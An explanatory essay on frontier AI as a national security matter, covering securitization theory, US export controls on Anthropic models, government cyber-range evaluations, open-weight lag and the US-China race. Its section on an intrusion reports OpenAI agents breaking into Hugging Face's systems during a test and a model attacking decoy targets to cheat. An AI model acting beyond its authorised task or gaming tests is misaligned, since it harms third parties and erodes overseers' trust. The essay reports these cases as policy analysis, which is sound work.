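# Frontier AI as a national security matter, and the idea of a national AI stack

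## What it means to call an AI model a national security matter

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time. Companies sell them as chatbots, programming assistants and office software. Several governments now also treat them as matters of national security, which for most of the last century meant armies, borders and weapons. In June 2026 the United States restricted two of these models under a kind of rule written for technology with military uses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic switched both models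 off for every customer that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without explaining them.

A model is a large file of *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model if they also have enough *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips. Training a model takes vastly more compute than answering any one question. Chips come up in nearly every argument about AI and security because both training and running a model depend on them.

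Most people who use a frontier model never have a copy of its weights. They send requests through a web page or other software to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can therefore refuse users, keep records, filter requests or shut down the service within hours. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download, and the developer cannot shut down copies that people already have.

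An *export control* is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people. US law also counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a *deemed export*), so Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It is harder to say what crosses the border when someone abroad uses a model through a server than when chips or a file of weights are shipped, because the model stays where it is. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on the export of certain closed-weight models (models whose developers keep the weights to themselves), but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) recounts. The letter of June 2026 went further than that rule by treating letting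 a foreigner use a model as exporting it. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes this legal position as novel.

### Securitization theory

These definitions leave open why a chatbot should count as a security matter. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of international relations, gave a general account of how any issue comes to count as a security matter. They call the process *securitization*, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

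The idea goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that some utterances change the world instead of describing it. A bride who says "I do," for example, is making a marriage. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that the word "security" works this way when an official uses it. By saying it, the official claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block the danger.

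Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) outlines the theory. A speaker with authority, usually a minister or another member of an elite, declares that something (the *referent object*) is in mortal danger. The referent object is most often the state, though it can be an industry, a national identity or the climate. An audience, which may be the public or other elites, has to accept the declaration to legitimise extraordinary measures. If the audience refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". The size of the harm does not determine whether something becomes a security matter. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet societies accept traffic deaths as a fact of life and have answered terrorism with mass surveillance and war.

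Lutnick's letter fits this scheme only partly. It has a speaker and a measure but no argument. Lutnick gave no basis for the restriction and his department declined to comment, so no audience heard a case it could accept or reject. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) allows for such cases, since officials can also securitize an issue through practice, by handling it as a threat. The audience is harder to identify. A review article, *‘Securitization’ revisited*, distinguishes an audience's moral support from its formal mandate. It gives the example of Tony Blair, who took Britain into Iraq in 2003 with Parliament's agreement but without public support. On that model, Lutnick's audience was Congress, which passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, long before Fable 5 existed. This is a generous reading. The theory's founders required only that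 a claim gain enough "resonance", a test the same review finds vague. If the audience can be this remote, almost any use of an old security law would pass that test.

*Desecuritization* means moving an issue out of the language of survival and back into ordinary bargaining, law and debate. Wæver's main example is détente in Cold War Europe. The communist governments regarded almost all contact between their societies and the West as dangerous. Western politicians such as Willy Brandt tried to remove their excuse for doing so by accepting the status quo first in order to change it later. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" He distrusted the security label because people in power can use it to take control of an issue, and because it gives the state the leading part in solving a problem, which is not always an improvement. Some critics of the school reply that certain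 problems, above all climate change, are so grave that they need resources only the label can mobilise.

One can read Anthropic's protest as a request for desecuritization. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, and said the June order did not meet that standard. A good deal of AI policy could be made without the security label. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results, which is no more than is standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. But they think a regime in which a government registers, monitors and controls every system above some level of capability would probably need the security label first.

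The Copenhagen scholars deliberately left out the question of whether a threat is real. For them, an issue becomes a security issue through what happens between a speaker and an audience, whatever the facts about the danger. This lets a historian explain how persuasion worked without first establishing whether the threat was real. George W. Bush, for example, persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction, although the stock did not exist. But it also means that the success or failure of an attempt to securitize AI is not evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

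Knudsen (2001), in *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, considered this a serious defect. He wrote that politicians do misperceive things, but large numbers of them rarely share the same illusion at the same time. In his view, real phenomena lay behind the word "threat" during the Cold War and still do, and scholars have to study them along with the perceptions. His stronger objection was that if researchers treat a claim of urgency as just one more argument that may or may not persuade, they lose interest in the situations where it is justified. Those are the situations in which a democracy most needs to know how to act fast and keep its procedures. Knudsen still found the concept useful for studying how officials make security policy, and it seems right to limit it to that use. The theory helps trace who said what to whom and what powers they gained by it, but tests and incident records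 are needed to establish whether a given model can help someone break into a power station.

### Danger, advantage and dependence

People who agree that AI is a security matter may have quite different threats in mind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts by US government bodies, experts and news media and found two vocabularies. The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, refers to China 696 times. Militarization makes up 10.67% of the codings in that report and regulation 3.34%. In Biden's executive order, militarization makes up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. Even within one government, then, "AI and national security" covers more than one subject. However, the two documents come from bodies with different jobs, and counting codes cannot show which vocabulary influences policy.

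Sorting the claims by what they assert is more useful for judging policy. They fall into three kinds, and evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others.

| Claim | Source of the threat | Policy that follows | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger:** hostile users could do serious harm with a model, so someone must control it | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states, at home or abroad | Restrict access and guard the weights | Proof that the model adds little to what such users can already do |
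| **Advantage:** the leader in AI gains power over its rivals, so the state must lead | A rival state that pulls ahead | Speed up, and slow the rival down | Proof that leads are short, or that they do not turn into power |
| **Dependence:** a state is insecure if others can cut off or control the AI it relies on | Any foreign supplier, friendly ones included | Own the supply, or enough of it to get by | Proof that substitutes are close at hand |

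A government that believes both of the first two claims has a problem, because its lead may shrink while it tests and restricts a model. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells trace what happens when one belief outweighs the other. States that worry mostly about misuse have a common interest, since a model that helps to make a biological weapon threatens all of them, and safeguards in one country protect the rest. States that worry mostly about each other spend more on the race and take less care. In 2024 a US commission on economic and security relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence sooner, a policy that responds to the advantage claim but does nothing about misuse.

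Some measures protect against both China and criminals. If Washington makes AI companies protect their model weights so that China cannot copy them, it also keeps the weights from criminals.

The dependence claim has different implications for different governments, because the power to cut off foreign users is an asset to the United States and a vulnerability for every other country. On 12 June, customers around the world learned how quickly a supplier's government could use that power. American customers lost the models too, so the episode shows how sudden a cut-off can be, but is weaker evidence of whether the United States would aim one at an ally. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, combine the dependence claim with the advantage claim in saying that nations with more independent control over their AI will hold the strategic advantage, while the others will have to accept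 the risks of a foreign supply chain. But they assume that AI becomes an instrument of national power that states compete over, and they acknowledge that this is open to debate. Their model works out what would follow if the advantage claim were true, so it is not evidence for the claim.

Governments can also respond to one kind of claim with a tool suited to another. If Anthropic understood the June order correctly, officials were worried that users could get past the safeguards on Fable 5 and use it to find software flaws. That is a danger claim, and it doesn't depend on the user's nationality. Export law, however, treats people differently depending on nationality. Read literally, the order barred foreign engineers on Anthropic's own staff from using the model but did not restrict American subscribers, even criminals.

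It is easiest to see how far the claims diverge when they apply to the same act. Suppose a US company trains a model close to the frontier and publishes the weights.

Anyone who holds the danger claim has reason to object to the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights and users can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The strength of this objection depends on what other available models can do. Anthropic said that other public models could also find the flaws in its own case. Releasing a new open-weight model adds little danger if other available models can already do the same things, but it may add a great deal if the model can do something they can't.

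The advantage claim can be argued both ways. Rival laboratories get for free what the company paid for, and the American lead shrinks to whatever better chips and engineers can add. On the other hand, foreign firms and universities may build on the American model instead of a Chinese one, which brings a different kind of influence. The answer depends on whether power comes from having the best model or from supplying the one that everybody uses.

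The release greatly helps governments outside the United States that worry about dependence. A ministry that runs its own copy of a model on its own machines need not fear a letter like Lutnick's. But the copy will become outdated, the company may keep its next model closed, and the machines still need chips made by somebody else. Clancy and Naugle compare AI with air power, where a country that buys fighter aircraft but cannot design and build them will always rely on a foreign partner. By that standard, the ministry is still dependent. If independence only requires that a state can run and govern its AI without another state's permission, the download has brought the ministry a good part of the way there.

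## The claim that frontier models are dangerous in the wrong hands

When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not put the model on general sale. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. This is the danger claim in a company's own words. To get from there to government action, one has to accept four premises:

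1. The model makes serious harm possible.
2. It adds much to what attackers can already do.
3. Restricting access keeps it from hostile users for long enough to matter.
4. The state should therefore have a say in who gets it.

Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks, because researchers can safely let a model attack an imitation company network. A critic may accept that a model can break into a network but doubt that it adds much to the tools criminals already have, or that anyone can keep the model from them for long.

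### What the models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds such networks and calls them *cyber ranges*. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

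The test networks were easy targets because the model began with access to them, no one was defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives these counts and reports that a setup error placed the models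 further inside the network than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. Some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible,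 "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, a threshold in its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also does so if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built a second test from 20 more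 recent flaws in case the model had seen the answers in training. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

The security company Irregular was slightly less impressed than AISI. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it judged that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings may differ only because the testers used different targets and different definitions of "hardened". Irregular also found that Astra was clearly better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly better at evasion, with success rates of 52% and 51%. The evasion result affects how far AISI's finding extends to systems defended by a real security team, because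 such a team depends on noticing intruders.

There is good evidence that the best models of late 2026 can do serious damage inside an ordinary company network that nobody is monitoring, but there is little evidence of what they can do against well-staffed defenders. This evidence also goes out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then solved the longest tasks in that test set every time, so the set can no longer measure the best models properly.

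### What they add to what attackers already have

It is easier to show that a model can do something harmful than to show that it adds to what attackers can already do. AISI tests each model alone on its ranges and compares it with earlier models. It did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A skilled criminal group might have broken into the same network without them, but it would have found it hard to do so for $168.

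The most evidence on real software comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The Firefox figures are especially useful because they compare two models on nearly the same product, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

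Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. Several months later, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information on software flaws, examined the flaws in the public ledger that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The model had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. This suggests that the model overstates severity, but if the same ratio held for all 6,202 flaws, more than 3,000 would still be serious.

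The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its claims. That last complaint is fair. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a partial answer to his claim that the model was no better than others. Some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, and scores on several of the first tests were so near the maximum that the tests could not separate good models from better ones. On newer tests, the April version was well ahead at developing attacks. The dispute affects policy as well as Anthropic's reputation, because there is little reason to withhold a model that is no better than its rivals.

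The number of flaws found also doesn't measure the number of victims. An attacker must turn a flaw into a working attack, find a target that has not fixed it, and avoid getting caught. Reports of real attacks better show what AI currently adds. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, in which attackers connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools. But according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the weaknesses they used were not new, and the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

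The danger claim can still hold even though the NCSC found nothing that a competent human could not do. If an attack takes little effort, a gang can try it on many more organisations, including ones that were never worth an expert's time. The finding is a stronger objection to restricting *frontier* models in particular. The public does not know which models these attackers used. If older or freely downloadable ones are good enough to exploit old weaknesses, restricting the newest model does nothing to stop this wave of attacks.

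The best-known case provides little evidence either way. In late November 2026 an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled it. Martin (2026) noted in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham did not describe what the AI had done, and that Downing Street would say only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. The government has also not named the attackers.

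Governments also fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A randomized trial of 153 novices tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped them with laboratory work, and found no significant effect. The trial had the kind of comparison group that the cyber tests lack, and its result is evidence against the claim that these models turned beginners into capable biologists.

The trial split 153 people about evenly into two groups, and about half of them completed the task. At that size, the groups' success rates would have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a smaller benefit could easily have gone undetected. The trial also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills. And it is old by the standards of this field. A cyber trial from the same period, mid-2025,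 would have included none of the models that have since completed AISI's cyber ranges. Models may have improved more slowly in biology, because they can't practise laboratory work the way they can practise programming, but the trial doesn't show whether they have. For now, the evidence that frontier models are dangerous in the wrong hands is much stronger for cyber than for biology.

### How long a restriction lasts

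Developers have restricted their models in different ways. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI offered Astra to all paying ChatGPT subscribers soon after rating it Critical. At first, only approved testers could use its most dangerous abilities, and OpenAI relied on safeguards to block them for everyone else. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In addition to the model's own refusals, OpenAI uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

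Both approaches stop being useful once another company releases an equally capable open-weight model, so the value of a restriction depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones.

In the summer of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about half a year in cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on short tasks, and like Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, on longer cyber ranges. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber. Epoch AI's estimate is at the upper end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range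 for GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

A joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, shows why no single number will do. AISI and CAISI (2026) ran it on The Last Ones shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. Together with AISI's earlier tests, this gives a rough history of one range:

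| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Closed | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | Closed | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | 3 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 1 | 17 |

Measured by the date of the first complete takeover, Kimi K3 was about three months behind. On average it performed as well as Opus 4.6, which is five months older. It was much weaker on ExploitBench, where the most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. A model may therefore catch up at moving through a badly defended network well before it can build new attacks. Past gaps also do not show how soon anyone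 will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview made. The NCSC nevertheless expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

A head start of four to seven months helps only if defenders use it. Mozilla did, and so did companies using a tool that Anthropic sells for finding and fixing flaws in their own code. Those companies fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, which suggests that defenders can do much of this work without access to a restricted model.

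Open-source software has fared worse. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. When the project was nearly five months old, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings. Garrity noted that it had passed fewer than a tenth of them on to maintainers. Only 2,736 were in the public ledger, which marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, a discrepancy he could not explain. Either number is a small fraction of the total, though the total includes minor flaws and some that will prove false. Five months is also about how long open-weight models take to catch up. The flaws that Anthropic is still holding back are not a secret advantage, because other people find them too. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the listed flaws before Anthropic reported them.

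The extra time gained by restricting a model therefore mostly helps organisations with their own engineers and money. Volunteers would benefit more from extra people to check reports and write fixes than from extra months. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion and plans to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and repairing them. Restriction also hinders defenders, because a model that refuses to help attackers will sometimes refuse to help defenders too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work.

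None of this yet shows why the state, rather than the developer, should decide who gets a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on its own initiative, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The better argument for the state is that a developer earns money by selling access, while its mistakes can harm others who never agreed to its terms, such as a hospital whose network fails because of a badly guarded model. A company's choice of early users also determines whose software gets safer first. This is a public matter, and a company has no obvious authority to decide it for other countries or for its competitors' customers.

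This argument supports giving governments a say over frontier models, which could be as modest as a right to test a model or to be told about it. It does not by itself support a power to forbid one. Officials also cannot simply ban the dangerous capabilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, so a government that blocks a model to stop attackers also keeps it from programmers.

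### An intrusion with no hostile user

In July 2026, OpenAI's *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks by using software tools, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. At the time, OpenAI was running these agents, which did not include Astra, through ExploitGym, a test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks.

Most people who make this claim have a hostile user in mind, but this case involved none. OpenAI now treats the misuse of a model by people separately from harmful actions that a model takes without anyone's authorisation. After the intrusion, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the model was more dangerous inside the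 laboratory than in customers' hands, and rules about which customers may have it would have applied too late to prevent the attack.

OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoy targets that a model could attack in order to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, and avoiding decoys is only indirect evidence of how a model will act when a real shortcut is available.

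*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, lists the intrusion between an espionage campaign uncovered by Anthropic and attacks reportedly carried out by suspected Chinese actors on government bodies in an Asian country. It then argues that the United States must build and keep "cyber overmatch", with faster AI for both attack and defence. This reasoning is partly sound, because an accident can reveal what a model is capable of, and a foreign intelligence service with a similar model could do the same on purpose. Some of the paper's proposals, such as binding deadlines for protecting critical infrastructure, would help against any attacker, human or not.

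But the case does not support the idea that the danger comes from abroad. An American company held the model lawfully and was testing it partly for safety reasons. Restricting access by nationality, as Washington did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, would have made no difference. Governments require chemical plants and laboratories that handle viruses to contain hazards, allow independent inspection of the containment, and report accidents promptly. Similar rules might have helped here, and they would matter just as much for a developer in China or France. If governments respond to the intrusion by asking companies to build better attacking agents more quickly, there will be more tests like the one that went out of control in July.

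## The claim that the United States and China are in a race

In Washington, the claim that a state must lead in AI is nearly always about China. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan, and President Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The case for racing depends on the assumptions that leading in AI brings large and lasting power, that the United States has a lead and can keep it, that regulating or sharing AI would give the lead away, and that a Chinese victory would be worse than accidents caused by haste. The evidence for these assumptions is uneven. For instance, tests show fairly clearly that American models are ahead, but they cannot measure how much power this brings.

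### Where the argument comes from

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made rivalry with China a main theme of its 2021 report. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. In 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (who had chaired the commission) and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states deter each other from seizing such an advantage by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

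*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists most leaders of the big AI companies among those who favour a race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. The idea has support in both American parties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report that President Biden's senior aides were privately just as determined to keep China from getting there first.

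Chinese officials describe their aims differently. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should rely on its own strength in AI and concentrate on applications. In 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun urged the UN Security Council to "oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony", and at Britain's AI safety summit that year Wu Zhaohui said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these statements, along with a blunter one in the party newspaper *People's Daily* from the computer scientist Gao Wen, who called AI the "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers.

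Beijing clearly wants to be strong in AI and to stop relying on foreigners for it, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on a sprint to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a stronger view, that the US-China race began as a Western "fiction" and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. That seems too strong now, because Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). Neither one company's roadmap nor the Chinese government's speeches at the UN prove what that government intends.

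### How large the lead is

Since 2023, every model at the frontier has come from the United States, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

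Some reports, by contrast, suggest that China has nearly caught up. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) claimed in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a ranking for front-end coding, which covers the parts of software that users see. However, the joint British and American test by AISI and CAISI found its cyber abilities well below the frontier. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, put the gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. Abiri cites similar figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

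Estimates of a 3 percent gap and a seven-month gap can both be right, because one compares scores and the other compares dates, and a small difference in score may take many months to close. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap between the two countries fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, perhaps only because the test had become too easy.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. This figure compares open models with closed ones, though people often confuse it with estimates of the gap between the United States and China. An American open-weight model would count as open, and a Chinese model whose developer kept the weights private would count as closed.

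All these estimates are based on public releases, so they may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because American companies often delay releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two-month figure is the author's personal estimate.

The American advantage in money and chips suggests that the country's lead should be even larger. Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China, according to Abiri, excluding government money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. ChinaTalk reports that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. The Institute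 for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this compute advantage alone should put them 13 months ahead, and that Chinese developers make up about half of that gap through *distillation*, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The evidence for this estimate is scarce, but it would explain how Chinese developers stay so close with so much less compute.

Abiri concludes that American leads don't last because knowledge leaks through published research, open-weight models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs. He is right that the lead from any one American advance is short-lived, since a Chinese model usually matches it within a year. But the United States has stayed ahead since 2023 because it keeps making new advances.

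Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that China's other strengths will reverse the US lead, though many Americans expect them to. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use more of it for compute. Chinese researchers abroad are not returning in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

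### What a lead of seven months is worth

Before an armed force can use a new model, it has to buy the model, connect it to classified networks, fit it into planning and weapons, and teach people when to trust it. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who expect procurement and practice to slow the gains from even brilliant ideas. If this takes two years, the model that reaches soldiers is far behind the one in the laboratory.

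If American and Chinese forces took equally long to adopt a new model, a seven-month American lead in the laboratory would still be a seven-month lead in the field. But if American forces needed 24 months and Chinese forces needed 17, that lead would disappear. A defence ministry may therefore gain more from faster adoption, which is one aim of the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, than from a slightly better model.

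A *Foreign Affairs* article, as summarized by Minval Politika, argues that the United States is adopting AI faster than China, contrary to what many observers believe. American companies are on average more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek had no systems to collect the data it needed. This evidence is about civilian use, and armies may differ, particularly in a state that can order its armed forces to adopt a technology.

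Hacking is probably an exception to the slow pace of military adoption. An intelligence service already has the staff and the targets, so it could start using a model like Mythos Preview within weeks. Seven months of unmatched skill at finding software flaws would be very useful to it, at least until defenders fixed those flaws.

Aschenbrenner's argument rests on a future *intelligence explosion*, not on today's models or armies. In this scenario, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so each advance speeds up the next. A seven-month lead at the start could become an enormous one by the end. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously and think its early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering depends on AI coding agents. Writers who fear the outcome imagine a superintelligence that makes a rival's nuclear weapons useless by finding every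 submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a perfect missile defence.

The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them. Others expect espionage to erase the advantage before it matters much. No one has seen an intelligence explosion, so no evidence settles the question. The belief that leading in AI brings lasting power therefore rests mostly on a forecast about future systems. For existing systems, the evidence supports only a temporary advantage, which is largest where a state can use a new model immediately.

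### Whether safety rules would lose the lead

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If so, any rule that delays American companies helps China. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It assumes that every extra month of speed improves national security more than oversight would by removing risks.

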